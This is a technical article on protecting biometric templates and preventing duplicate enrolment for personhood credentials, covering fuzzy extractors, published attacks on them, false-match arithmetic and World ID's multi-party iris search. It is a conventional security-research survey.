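Suppose a system hashes 250,000 selections of 110 bits each from a template, and 5 percent of the bits flip at random between scans. The chance that a selection stays the same is 0.95¹¹⁰, or about 0.35 percent, so nearly 900 of the hashes match. If 10 percent of the bits flip, only about two match. Templates of unrelated people differ in about half their bits and would almost never share a hash. Longer selections are harder to guess, but fewer of them match when scans are noisy.

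Bienstock and colleagues estimate that even the most predictable of the 110-bit selections has about 74 bits of min-entropy, so an attacker's best single guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁷⁴. If this held for real faces, the system would need no secret key. But the estimate comes from synthetic faces with similar expressions in both images. It also relies on a statistical model, because the 100,000 synthetic people form only about 5 billion pairs, too few to observe anything much rarer than 2⁻³². When expressions varied, the selections had to be shorter and had low entropy. For that case, they propose replacing the cryptographic hash with a keyed function and keeping the key in protected hardware.

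Song and colleagues try to remove the noise before hashing. They train several classifiers on a fixed group of people, and each classifier numbers the people differently. For each scan, the classifiers' outputs form a string of numbers. This string is usually identical every time the same person is scanned, so an ordinary hash works. On one face dataset, the system accepted 98.61 percent of genuine attempts and about one in 1.8 million false ones. The method suits a company checking its staff better than an issuer looking for duplicates, because a newcomer isn't in the group the classifiers were trained on.

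### Encryption

Encryption avoids the noise problem because whoever holds the key can recover the original template. *Homomorphic* encryption lets a server compute the distance between two encrypted templates without decrypting them. In *IDFace* (2025), one server stores the encrypted templates and another holds the secret key. A thief who copies only the first server's database cannot distinguish the records from random strings, so for that thief they are irreversible and unlinkable.

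Anyone with the key can recover the original biometrics from encrypted records and link records of the same person. Under ISO/IEC's standard, encrypted data therefore does not count as a "pseudonymous identifier", its term for a properly protected record, if the cipher allows recovery of the original before comparison. The key can be kept on a separate server from the data, but Bienstock and colleagues object that the key server can be compromised just as easily. Separation still helps, because a thief has to break into both servers, but only if they have different staff, software and owners.

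Encrypting the database doesn't stop the matcher's answers from leaking information about the template. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) showed that an attacker with enough attempts can reconstruct a template from accept-or-reject answers alone, however the stored copy is protected. Any system that returns these answers therefore has to limit attempts.

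### How many guesses a thief needs

If the noise problem were solved and every scan of an eye gave the same string, would a hash of that string be safe?

Giving each of 8 billion people a different string takes 33 bits, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. That is enough if someone assigns the strings in order, but if the strings are random, two people may get the same one. Eight billion people form about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so it takes about 65 bits to bring the expected number of collisions down to one, and a few more to make any collision unlikely.

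Resisting a thief who has copied the database takes far more possibilities, because the thief can guess offline without being locked out after ten attempts. At a million guesses a second, a computer can try 2³³ possibilities in less than two and a half hours. Trying 2⁶⁵ would take it over a million years, but a million computers could do it in little more than a year. Durbet and Lafourcade give 128 bits as today's minimum for moderate cryptographic security.

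A thief's task is easier against a real matcher, which has to tolerate noise and so accepts anything close enough. If a randomly chosen stranger matches Ana's record with probability *f*, the FMR, then a thief trying strangers one by one needs 1/*f* attempts on average. The security in bits is −log₂ *f*, however long the template is. An FMR of one in ten billion gives only about 33 bits, which takes less than three hours on average to break at a million guesses a second. Reaching 128 bits would require an FMR of 2⁻¹²⁸ or lower. Durbet and Lafourcade know of no system that comes close. The best results they cite, from tests by the US standards institute NIST, are between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹·⁶, or 27 to 32 bits. Song and colleagues' system gives about 21 bits on their face set.

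A thief who doesn't care whose record they match needs about 1/(*N* × *f*) attempts, where *N* is the number of people enrolled and *f* is the false match rate (FMR). With 10 million people and an FMR of one in ten billion, that is about 1,000 attempts, although each may require a comparison with all 10 million records.

The thief also needs plausible biometrics to try, which image generators can provide. The average of 1/*f* guesses applies to random guessing. A state with passport photographs of 50 million citizens needs at most 50 million guesses to search a face database for all of them, and one guess to check whether Ana is there.

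### Making guesses harder

Password databases hash each password together with a *salt*, a random public string that differs for each user. This prevents a thief from computing one table of hashes and using it against everybody, but Durbet and Lafourcade note that the thief can still attack each record separately. Salts also slow deduplication, since the issuer must hash each newcomer's biometric once for every salt in the database.

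A deliberately slow hash helps more. If each guess took a second, 2³³ guesses would take one processor 272 years, but 10,000 rented processors would finish in ten days. A slow hash also does little against someone who already has a photograph of the person they are looking for.

An issuer could also combine several parts of the body. If errors for the two eyes were independent, requiring both to match would turn an FMR of 10⁻¹⁰ into 10⁻²⁰, or 66 bits. Four such biometrics would together exceed 128 bits. But the system would have to hash them together, because a thief could guess separate hashes one at a time. A bad scan of any one would then change the hash, and a cheat could deliberately give a bad scan to enrol again. Someone with good images of all four would still need only one guess.

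The missing entropy has to come from a secret outside the body. A user-chosen password would work for verification, but not for deduplication, because a cheat could enrol again with a new password. Deduplication needs a secret that is the same for everyone and that users can't control. An issuer could keep it in protected hardware, divide it among several organisations, or use it through an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), a keyed hash that a server helps to compute without learning the input or the output. A thief with the database would then have to send every guess to whoever holds the secret, who can refuse after a few attempts.

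### What "irreversible" can mean

If an issuer hashes scans with a strong secret key, someone who steals only the stored records can't feasibly recover a scan or check whether a given person has enrolled. But a keyed hash needs a stable input, just as an ordinary hash does, so the noise problem must still be solved. *Fuzzy extractors* are meant to solve it by deriving the same key from slightly different scans.

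If a transformation uses no secret, calling it "irreversible" can mean only that nobody has yet found an efficient way to reverse it. Irreversibility does little to protect someone whose photograph is already in a government file, because the government can apply the same transformation to that photograph and compare the result with the stored template.

Even the stronger claim doesn't cover everyone who might trace a person to an account. An issuer that holds both the records and the key can test any face or iris, and a court can order it to do so. Dividing the key among independent organisations makes this harder, but they could still cooperate or receive the same order. The protection also lasts only as long as the key stays secret. If a thief copies the database today and the key leaks in ten years, the old copy becomes searchable. Changing the key then won't protect the people in it,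 because they still have the same eyes.

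## Fuzzy extractors: a stable key from a noisy scan

A fuzzy extractor turns noisy scans of one person into a stable key that ordinary cryptography can use. Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, defined it as a pair of algorithms:

- *Gen* ("generate") runs at enrolment. From a template *w* it computes a key *R* and a public string *P*, the helper data.
- *Rep* ("reproduce") runs at each later scan. From the new template *w*′ and the helper data it computes *R* again, provided that *w*′ differs from *w* in at most *t* bits.

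Nobody has to store *R*. A server can keep *P* and a hash of *R*, run Rep on a fresh scan and check that the hashes match. A system can also generate a signing key from *R*, so a phone could rebuild its owner's credential secret from a scan instead of keeping it in memory. After a leak, running Gen again gives a new key from the same eye, which an ordinary hash cannot do.

### What the definition guarantees

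The guarantee depends on how hard *w* is to guess. *Min-entropy* measures this by the attacker's best single guess:

H∞(*W*) = −log₂ (probability of the most likely template)

If one in every 1,024 eyes shared a single template, the min-entropy would be at most 10 bits, even if every other eye had a unique template.

Dodis and colleagues require that, for every distribution of templates with min-entropy of at least *m*, the pair (*R*, *P*) lies within statistical distance ε of (*U*, *P*), where *U* is a uniformly random string as long as the key. Statistical distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. It equals the greatest advantage anyone could have in telling the real key from a random one, even with unlimited computing power. They suggest that ε = 2⁻⁸⁰ is small enough in practice.

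This protects the key but not necessarily the biometric. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) describes an extractor whose key is a rounded-off copy of the template. This extractor would satisfy the definition if templates were uniformly random, but anyone who stole the key would also have the biometric. Practical designs avoid this by putting the key through a one-way hash.

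### The code-offset construction on eight bits

The classic way to build a fuzzy extractor uses an error-correcting code, a set of strings called codewords. They differ from each other in enough places that a codeword with a few wrong bits is still closer to the original than to any other codeword. In a toy code with the codewords 00000000, 11111000, 00011111 and 11100111, any two differ in at least five places, so a decoder can correct up to two errors.

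Ana's template at enrolment is again 10110010, and a month later it is 10110110.

1. At enrolment, Gen picks a codeword at random, say 11100111.
2. It writes a 1 wherever the template and the codeword differ. This gives the offset 01010101, which goes into the helper data.
3. Gen computes the key from the template with a randomness extractor, a kind of hash that turns an unevenly distributed input into a shorter, nearly uniform string. The extractor's random seed also goes into the helper data.
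4. A month later, Rep takes the new template and flips the bits that the offset marks. The result is 11100011.
5. The nearest codeword is 11100111, one bit away. Rep flips the marked bits of that codeword and gets 10110010, the template from enrolment.
6. Rep applies the extractor with the same seed and gets the same key.

For the stranger's template from the earlier example, 00101011, step 4 gives 01111110. This differs from the nearest codewords in three bits, more than the code can repair, so the stranger gets no key.

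A thief who copies the offset can flip the marked bits of each codeword in turn. That gives four candidates for Ana's template: 01010101, 10101101, 01001010 and 10110010. The offset has cut 256 possibilities to four, a loss of six bits. In general, with a code of 2ᵏ codewords of *n* bits, the offset reduces min-entropy by up to *n* − *k* bits. If every 8-bit template were equally likely, Ana's would have two bits left. If real eyes produced only 64 of the 256 templates, hers would have started with six bits and none would be guaranteed to remain, because the thief might well find that only one of the four candidates could have come from a real eye.

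To make the key nearly uniform, Dodis and colleagues' extractor loses another 2 log₂(1/ε) − 2 bits, or 158 bits when ε is 2⁻⁸⁰.

### The entropy budget of an iris

Demarest, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *FiveEyes*, calculate how many bits error correction uses up in a 1,024-bit iris template when about 19 percent of the bits change between scans of the same eye. Even with a perfect code, correcting a share μ of errors in an *n*-bit template uses up *n* × *h*(μ) bits, where *h*(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ). For μ = 0.19, *h* is about 0.70.

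| | If all bits were independent | At realistic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Min-entropy of the template | 1,024 | under 250 |
| Cost of correcting 19% errors | 718 | 718 |
| Left over | 306 | below −468 |

The left-hand column would be enough, since it leaves a 148-bit key after subtracting the extractor's 158 bits. But the bits of an iris template depend on each other, and the "under 250" figure comes from statistical tests that Demarest and colleagues themselves call optimistic. Other researchers have designed features with no correlation between pairs, but larger groups of bits still depend on each other.

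A negative balance means that the proof guarantees nothing, but it doesn't give a thief a method of attack. There is also a more lenient condition, whose threshold depends only on *n* and *t*. According to *Robust and Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-entropy Rate Randomness Sources* (2024), designs of this type cannot yield any key unless the min-entropy is at least *t* log₂(*n*/*t*). For 195 errors in 1,024 bits, that is about 467 bits, so the iris fails this condition too. A code that corrects errors in only 19 percent of the bits would still reject every scan that is noisier than average.

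### Sample-then-lock

*Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-Entropy Distributions* (Canetti, Fuller and colleagues, 2016) describes a different construction that publishes no error-correction data. Gen chooses a random key and locks many copies of it, each under a different subset of the template's bits. Rep tries the same subsets of the new template and recovers the key if at least one subset has no errors.

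Each lock is a *digital locker*, a form of encryption meant to stay secure even when the password is hard to guess but not uniformly random. In the version that Demarest and colleagues use, Gen hashes the subset together with a random number, which it stores beside the locker. It then combines the hash with 128 zeros followed by the key. Rep reverses this using its own subset. If the output starts with 128 zeros, the rest is the key. Otherwise the output looks random, and Rep moves on to the next lock.

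If a fifth of the bits flip at random, a 60-bit subset stays unchanged with probability 0.8⁶⁰, or about 1.5 in a million. With 250,000 subsets, the chance that at least one stays unchanged is about 32 percent. Demarest and colleagues measured 42 percent on real irises with these numbers. Longer subsets are harder to guess but stay unchanged less often, so every such system trades security against its true accept rate (TAR), the share of genuine scans that recover the key.

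Sample-then-lock assumes that subsets of the bits in an iris scan have high min-entropy, which is a weaker assumption than that the bits are independent.

### From 32 bits to 105

A 2019 iris system had a claimed security of 32 bits at a true accept rate of 60 percent, using a million subsets. In *A Secure and Practical Sample-then-lock Scheme for Iris Recognition*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2022) broke such schemes in fewer than 2²⁰ attempts, which takes about a second at a million guesses per second. One attack recovered the key and another recovered the enrolled iris template, both by targeting the subsets that were easiest to guess.

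Demarest and colleagues traced the overestimate to an error in the proof behind sample-then-lock, which assumed that every subset had average entropy. A thief needs to open only one locker and will start with the weakest. In one set of 500,000 subsets, the median had 67 bits of min-entropy and the weakest had 52. Zhu and colleagues had proposed choosing subsets separately for each eye and hiding them among dummy lockers, which they claimed would give over 100 bits. Demarest and colleagues object that the choice of subsets may reveal something about the eye to a thief.

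*FiveEyes* instead uses the same subsets for everyone. It favours bits that stay the same between scans of one eye but differ between eyes, then discards the weakest subsets. In one setting with 250,000 subsets, the weakest had 37 bits of security. Dropping the worst 50,000 raised the minimum to 50 bits but lowered the TAR from 51 to 45 percent. A stricter setting gave 65 bits with a TAR of 12 percent. Taking three scans at login and using the majority value of each bit raised the original 51 percent TAR to 81 percent without reducing security.

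*Fuzzy Extractors are Practical* (Shukla, Demarest and colleagues, 2025) then reported 105 bits at a TAR of 92 percent, using better features and a better way of choosing subsets. Its authors include all five from *FiveEyes*. This is a large improvement in a year and a half, and part of it is in what can be proved. The corrected proof in *FiveEyes* limits a thief's chance of success after *q* guesses to *q*(*q* + 1)/2^ν, where ν is the min-entropy of the weakest subset. Because *q* is squared, a ν of 105 would rule out only attacks of up to about 2⁵² guesses. Shukla and colleagues tightened the older analysis, "nearly doubling security under reasonable assumptions", which is roughly the gain one would expect from removing the square.

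### How 105 bits fits with the guessing argument

An attacker can expect to fool a matcher with a false match rate of *f* after about 1/*f* random guesses, so the best tested systems provide 27 to 32 bits of security. The same limit applies to sample-then-lock, because a stranger whose eye opens a locker gets the key. The claim of 105 bits therefore implies a false match rate of no more than about 2⁻¹⁰⁵.

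If the weakest subset has 105 bits of min-entropy, a random stranger opens any given locker with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. With 200,000 lockers, the number *FiveEyes* uses in its 50-bit setting, the chance of opening at least one is at most about 1 in 2 × 10²⁶. No experiment could confirm this, because even comparing every living person with every other would give far too few pairs.

The 27 to 32 bits come from error rates that testers measured, while the 105 bits come from an estimate of min-entropy, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Shukla and colleagues say the accuracy of that estimate is their only statistical assumption, and a necessary one. That seems right, since any key drawn from a biometric can be no harder to guess than the biometric itself.

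Entropy is usually estimated with a test by John Daugman, whose work underlies much of iris recognition. Demarest and colleagues used it for *FiveEyes*. The test uses the distances between templates of different eyes. If templates consisted of 1,024 independent fair coin tosses, any two would differ in about half their bits, with a standard deviation of 1.56 percentage points. Correlations between bits increase the standard deviation. If it doubles, the templates are equivalent to a quarter as many tosses, and the test gives 256 bits. If the distances have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the number of equivalent tosses is μ(1 − μ)/σ², and multiplying it by *h*(μ) gives the entropy.

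The test measures the spread of ordinary distances, while min-entropy depends on the single most likely template. Suppose a drooping eyelid spoiled one scan in a million in exactly the same way. The min-entropy could then be at most 20 bits, but the spread of distances would hardly change. Demarest and colleagues state that they assume the test gives the min-entropy. They had little choice, because a provably accurate estimate needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the entropy. Their images came from 356 people, and they trained on left eyes and tested on 286 right eyes. Those right eyes form 40,755 pairs, enough to observe coincidences with probabilities down to about 2⁻¹⁵.

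The 105 bits are a reasonable estimate, but they depend on a model that nobody can check at that scale, so it would be unwise to treat them like 105 bits of a randomly generated key. Other designs are much weaker, even by their published figures. *Closing the Performance Gap in Biometric Cryptosystems* (2025) studies fuzzy vaults, which are related to fuzzy extractors but older, and which hide a secret under a set of biometric features. At settings that accept 98 to 99.6 percent of genuine users, its improved vaults have a false-accept security of about 8 bits for fingerprints and irises and 11 for faces. An attacker who tried other people's biometrics would get in after a few hundred or a couple of thousand attempts.

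### Faces and the PIPE attack

Software compares face templates by straight-line distance, not by the number of differing bits, so a face extractor replaces the error-correcting code with a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Facial-FE, one of the few face extractors with workable parameters, moves a template to the nearest grid point and publishes the offset. The key is a hash of the template and the offset.

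Prabhakar and colleagues found that the offset leaks too much information because it shows where a template sits inside its grid cell. Faces aren't distributed to fit the grid, so one person's templates often fall on both sides of a border between two cells. An attacker can run candidate faces through Rep and rule out anyone whose photographs give inconsistent keys. In a test with 10,000 identities, this reduced the uncertainty about the key from 3.62 bits to 0.024 with one lattice and from 4.98 bits to 0.06 with another. The starting figures are low because the dataset is small, and only the drop matters. Choosing a random grid point, as Dodis and colleagues do, didn't help, because an attacker can use the grid point nearest the published offset to recover nearly the same information.

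Their attack, PIPE, uses this leak to reconstruct faces. The attacker runs public photographs through the protection scheme, trains a network to rebuild each face from its protected record and helper data, and then gives the network a stolen record. PIPE succeeded against the earlier extractors more than 60 percent of the time, while previous attacks had succeeded as little as 0.8 percent of the time. Someone who had tested the randomised scheme only with the previous attacks would have thought it safe.

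Prabhakar and colleagues offer a replacement, Snapper-FE, which withstood PIPE and the other attacks they tried. They consider its speed and accuracy usable, and they prove it secure under assumptions about the entropy of face templates. The proof is a better reason for confidence than the failed attacks because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But it depends on the entropy of faces, which they describe as computationally infeasible to measure directly, and the iris systems have the same limitation.

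### One eye and several issuers

A person who enrols the same eye with three issuers leaves three sets of helper data. Dodis and colleagues explicitly excluded this case from their analysis, and the code-offset construction works badly in it.

Suppose a second issuer scans Ana as 10110110 and picks the codeword 00011111, which gives the offset 10101001. A thief who has both offsets marks the places where they differ and gets 11111100, which is one bit away from the codeword 11111000. In a code of this type, the difference between two codewords is itself a codeword, so the thief's result is a codeword with a few bits flipped where Ana's scans differed. Two unrelated eyes would usually give a string far from every codeword, at least with practical codes of realistic length. The thief can therefore link Ana's records at the two issuers without learning either template.

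Another face extractor that Prabhakar and colleagues examined fails more completely. It hides a template *x* of 180 numbers by publishing *A* and *Ab* + *x*, where *A* is a random matrix and *b* is a secret vector of 60 numbers. Multiplying by a matrix that cancels *A* removes *b* and leaves 120 equations in 180 unknowns, too few to solve for *x*. A second enrolment adds another 120, which is enough. Prabhakar and colleagues enrolled each of 1,000 images twice and recovered every template exactly. A thief would have to cope with noise in the equations, because two real visits would give slightly different templates.

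A *reusable* fuzzy extractor stays secure when several organisations enrol noisy versions of the same biometric. Sample-then-lock is reusable if its digital lockers stay secure when a thief sees many of them together. Each issuer uses fresh random numbers and a fresh key, so the records have nothing visible in common. This protects Ana from thieves who have only the records, but an issuer that has scanned her eye can still run Rep against another issuer's records and find hers.

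### Why a fuzzy extractor cannot stop a second enrolment

Fuzzy extractors suit verification, where the phone or server has already identified whose helper data to use. In deduplication, the newcomer gives no name or a false one. Gen is also randomised, so if Ana enrols twice, she gets two unrelated keys and two unrelated sets of helper data, and comparing her new record with the old ones doesn't reveal the duplicate. The issuer has to run Rep on the newcomer's scan with every stored helper string, which Bienstock and colleagues call computationally infeasible for a large database.

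In *FiveEyes*, one processor core tests about 10,000 lockers a second, so trying all 200,000 lockers of one person takes about 20 seconds. An honest newcomer opens none of them, so Rep can never stop early. Checking one newcomer against 10 million enrolled people would take more than six years of processor time. Demarest and colleagues expect that better programming could make the system 10 to 100 times faster, but even a 100-fold speedup would leave more than three weeks. At 96 bytes per locker, the records would take up about 190 terabytes.

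Even an instant search would miss some duplicates, because a cheat passes as a new person if their second scan fails to open their first record. At a TAR of 92 percent, 8 in 100 second scans fail even when people aren't trying to cheat. At the 45 percent TAR of *FiveEyes*, 55 in 100 fail.

Bienstock and colleagues avoid the search with a system that grew out of sample-then-lock. It hashes selections of bits without adding random numbers, so equal selections give equal hashes. The server can therefore keep all the hashes in one table and look up a newcomer's directly, in a time that doesn't depend on how many people have enrolled.

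But if the hash is public, anyone with a copy of the table and a scan of Ana can look her up just as quickly. Restoring the randomness would only delay a thief who has her scan and the randomised records, because the thief can run the same search as the issuer and finish it in under six hours on 10,000 rented cores. The issuer would have to repeat that search for every newcomer, but the thief needs it only once. Keeping the thief out still requires a secret held outside the database.

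## Checking that nobody enrols twice

The second premise, that nobody can enrol twice, requires the issuer to compare each newcomer's template with every template it already holds, because a fuzzy extractor can't recognise a returning person who gives no name. The comparison must be accurate enough for millions of people, and the issuer must make it without keeping a database that a thief could read. The result must also still be true when the issuer hands over the credential, which is a separate problem.

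### The biometric birthday problem

In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, Daugman applies the same reasoning to biometrics and asks how many people can enrol before the software probably mistakes one of them for another.

*N* people form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair of strangers matches with a probability equal to the false match rate (FMR), a false match somewhere becomes more likely than not when

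(1 − FMR)^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2) < 0.5

Take natural logarithms of both sides. For a small FMR, ln(1 − FMR) is almost exactly −FMR, and ln 0.5 is −0.693, so the condition becomes

*N*(*N* − 1)/2 × FMR > 0.693

With many people, *N*(*N* − 1) is nearly *N*², which gives

*N* ≈ √(1.386 / FMR)

Daugman takes a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000 as a good benchmark for face recognition across varied conditions. At that rate, a false match is more likely than not among 38 people, because they form 703 pairs and the chance that no pair falsely matches is 0.999⁷⁰³, or 0.495. An FMR of one in a million raises the number of people needed for about even odds of a false match to only 1,177, and one in a trillion raises it to 1.2 million. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people, so enrolling ten times as many people at the same risk requires an FMR a hundred times lower.

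Irises tell people apart far better than faces do. If two iris codes count as a match only when at most 29 percent of their bits differ, Daugman's model predicts an FMR of about 10⁻¹⁰. A person's two irises are almost as different as those of two strangers, so requiring both eyes to match lowers the FMR to about 10⁻²⁰. The formula then allows about 12 billion people, which is more than are alive today.

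Good evidence supports the single-eye part of this calculation. The US standards institute NIST made 1.2 trillion comparisons between 315,000 iris images and 3.9 million from a distant population, chosen so that nobody would be in both sets. With a 30 percent threshold, the model predicted one false match in 1.1 billion comparisons, and NIST found one in 2 billion. At 28 percent, the model predicted one in 92 billion, and NIST found one in 40 billion. No experiment can check the two-eye figure of 10⁻²⁰ in the same way. That figure assumes that errors in the two eyes are independent, which could fail if something such as drooping eyelids spoils both scans.

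The model's predictions also vary between populations. Daugman reports between 225 and 265 bits of entropy for irises from different ethnic groups, with 228 bits in a West African database. At a 28 percent threshold and one eye per person, the safe population is 134,000 people at 225 bits and 1.02 million at 265 bits. By the square-root formula, the false match rate at 225 bits is nearly 60 times the rate at 265 bits.

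### One newcomer among 18 million

The probability that a newcomer collides with at least one of the *N* people already enrolled is 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ, which is close to *N* × FMR as long as the result is small. This differs from the birthday problem, which concerns collisions between any two people.

Suppose an issuer has enrolled 18 million people, who form 1.62 × 10¹⁴ pairs.

| FMR | Chance that an honest newcomer matches somebody | Expected false matches among all pairs |
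|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 16% | 1.6 million |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18% | 16,200 |
| 1 in 40 trillion | 1 in 2.2 million | 4 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 in 5.6 trillion | 0.0000016 |

At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 40 trillion, there is a 98 percent chance of at least one collision, but only about four newcomers would be wrongly refused. Reducing the chance of any collision to one half would require an FMR of about 1 in 234 trillion. An issuer can cope with four wrong refusals, so the risk to each newcomer is a better guide to whether enrolment works than the chance of any collision.

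World's own figure of 1 in 40 trillion appears in WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of older whitepaper text about the Orb. The same text gives the probability that codes from two different eyes differ in less than 38 percent of their bits as 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The square of that is 1 in 39 trillion, so the figure seems to have been calculated by assuming that a person's two eyes are independent. The test described in the text covered only 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people, all classified correctly. Even if every pair had come from different people, an error-free result would rule out only false match rates above about one in a million.

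Someone enrolling a second time gets through only if the system fails to match them to their own earlier record, an error called a false non-match. This depends on a single record, so at a given threshold the risk doesn't grow with the database. But an issuer with more members needs a stricter threshold to avoid refusing honest newcomers, so it will miss more duplicates.

### Both eyes or either eye

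An issuer faces the same trade-off when deciding how to combine the results from two eyes. It can call a newcomer a duplicate if either eye matches, or only if both do. WorldDAO cites results for an algorithm from the company NEC with an FMR of 10⁻⁸ and a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 4.5 percent per eye. If errors in the two eyes are independent, the two rules compare as follows.

| A duplicate means | FMR | Returning people missed | Honest newcomers refused with 18 million enrolled |
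|---|---|---|---|
| Either eye matches | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.2% | 30% |
| Both eyes match | 10⁻¹⁶ | 8.8% | 1 in 560 million |

WorldDAO concludes that an issuer needs the both-eyes rule to enrol billions of people, because the either-eye rule stops working at a few million users. That is correct for honest newcomers. But under the both-eyes rule, someone who wants a second credential has to spoil the scan of only one eye, and the 8.8 percent figure covers people who weren't trying to evade the check.

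### How World ID searches iris codes

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several servers compute a result from data without any of them seeing all of it. Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) designed such a protocol for World ID in *Large-Scale MPC*. The Orb turns each eye into a code of 12,800 bits and a mask that marks unusable bits, for example where eyelashes cover the iris. To compare two codes, the servers check whether the share of differing bits is below a threshold, counting only bits that are usable in both.

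To make this easy to compute, the Orb writes a usable 0 as +1, a usable 1 as −1 and a masked bit as 0. Multiplying two codes position by position and adding up the products gives +1 for each agreement and −1 for each disagreement. If *v* bits are usable in both codes and *D* of them differ, the sum is *v* − 2*D*. The condition *D*/*v* < *r* is then the same as

sum > (1 − 2*r*) × *v*

Ana's two eight-bit scans, 10110010 and 10110110, differ in one bit. If an eyelash hides the last bit of the second scan, seven usable bits remain. Six agree and one differs, so the sum is 6 − 1 = 5. If scans match when fewer than 38 percent of usable bits differ, the sum must exceed 0.24 × 7, or 1.68, so Ana's scans match. The stranger's 00101011 agrees with Ana's first scan in four bits and differs in four, so the sum is 0 and the scans don't match.

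The servers do this arithmetic on *secret shares*. To share the number −1, the Orb picks a random straight line that has height −1 at position zero, such as −1 + 4*x*. It gives each of the three servers one of the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 3, 7 and 11. Any two heights determine the line, and therefore the secret, but a single height reveals nothing because the real protocol works in a finite number system where every possible secret is equally consistent with that height.

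Suppose the corresponding entry in the database is +1, shared along 1 + 2*x* as 3, 5 and 7. Each server multiplies its two shares, which gives 9, 35 and 77. These products lie on a parabola whose value at *x* = 0 is the product of the secrets. Three points determine a parabola, so that value is 3 × 9 − 3 × 35 + 77 = −1. Shares can also be added, so each server can add up its products for all 12,800 positions alone and communicate only about the total. The servers then jointly compare the total with the threshold and combine the results for the whole database into one bit, match or no match.

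Bloemen and colleagues used three servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors, and reached 4.29 billion code comparisons a second. Checking one newcomer takes 62 comparisons per enrolled person, because the system compares both eyes and tries 31 rotations of each to allow for a tilted head. Searching 18 million people would therefore take about a quarter of a second.

The work still grows in proportion to the database. *Biometric security at any scale*, by World contractor Inversed Tech, describes a move to a search method called HNSW, which links similar codes in a graph and follows the links towards the closest ones. With HNSW, the work grows only logarithmically, but the rollout was unfinished when the company wrote. The method is also approximate, so it can miss a duplicate that a full comparison would find.

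### Who has to be honest

World previously used a two-server version. Least Authority's *World* summarises an audit, completed in November 2024, of the three-server version and its new way of sharing data. This version also protects the masks, which the servers used to hold in plain form. According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, the operators since 2025 have been the engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. Neither the World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity, the company that develops the Orb, runs a server.

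Bloemen and colleagues assume an *honest majority*, meaning that at most one of the three servers colludes or is compromised. Two operators who pooled their shares could reconstruct every iris code in the database. A thief or a court would also need the shares from two servers to do so.

They also assume that the servers are *semi-honest*, meaning that each server follows the protocol, though its operator may try to learn what they can from the messages it receives. A server that deviated from the protocol could turn "match" into "no match" by altering its share of the final bit. Its operator could then sell second enrolments without learning anything about anyone's eyes. Bloemen and colleagues note that their protocols can be adapted to withstand servers that deviate in this way, and report preliminary experiments.

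Publishing only one bit, whether a newcomer matches somebody, protects people who have enrolled. It also protects cheats, because the issuer doesn't learn whom they match and so can't cancel their existing credential or count their failed attempts.

### Homomorphic encryption and aid registers

*BioZKFHE* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs the search on homomorphically encrypted face templates. One computer holds the encrypted database, compares each newcomer's encrypted template with it and produces proofs that it did the arithmetic correctly. A committee shares the decryption key, checks the proofs and decrypts the answer. This catches cheating by the search computer, which World ID's published protocol assumes won't happen. But checking the proofs requires secret data, so outsiders can't do it and have to trust that fewer than a set number of committee members collude.

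A search with proofs is slow, taking about 22 to 44 seconds for 10,000 to 40,000 templates. At that pace, checking one newcomer against a database of 18 million would take hours. Xin and colleagues also assume that whoever encrypts the newcomer's template does so honestly.

Aid agencies have the same problem on a smaller scale. For *Janus*, EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues (2023) worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose typical programme supports 1,000 to 10,000 people. The registration station and a second party run by the aid organisation jointly check a newcomer's biometrics. The station learns only whether the newcomer has already registered, and the second party doesn't learn even that. EdalatNejad and colleagues built versions using MPC, homomorphic encryption and a protected area inside a processor. Bloemen and colleagues report that, for 8,000 people, the check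 takes 50 milliseconds with the protected processor and 40 seconds with homomorphic encryption, and that MPC is slower still. They also point out that researchers regularly break the protection on such processors.

Even a yes-or-no answer about whether someone has enrolled can be dangerous. EdalatNejad and colleagues cite the biometric devices that the US Army left in Afghanistan, which the Taliban used to find people connected with it. Janus therefore doesn't let a station search alone, so the aid organisation can cut off a captured one remotely. An issuer of personhood credentials needs similar control over its scanners, because otherwise anyone holding one could scan a person to find out whether they have enrolled.

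*xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) describes a system for finding people registered with several aid organisations at once. It compares names, birth dates and similar details, and avoids biometrics because collecting them is so intrusive. In tests on synthetic records, the system missed 0.6 percent of duplicates, and a run at the target size took three hours. But Rausch and colleagues assume that registrants don't lie, and call the method inappropriate where they can lie undetected. Someone who wants a second personhood credential would give another name. Staff also check each suspected duplicate against the full records, which an issuer that deliberately keeps no names can't do.

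### Correct answers that still allow two credentials

Suppose the search is private and every answer is correct. Wang and colleagues show that a person can still enrol twice if the issuer doesn't tie the answer to what happens next. BioBind, their design, sets four conditions for enrolment:

- **One capture.** The template that the issuer searches for, the template it adds to the database and the commitment in the credential all come from the same scan.
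- **A faithful update.** Each successful enrolment adds exactly that template in the next free place and leaves the others unchanged.
- **A current answer.** The issuer uses the answer "unique" only if nobody has joined the database since the search began.
- **A correct answer.** "Unique" means that the template matches nothing in the database that the issuer searched.

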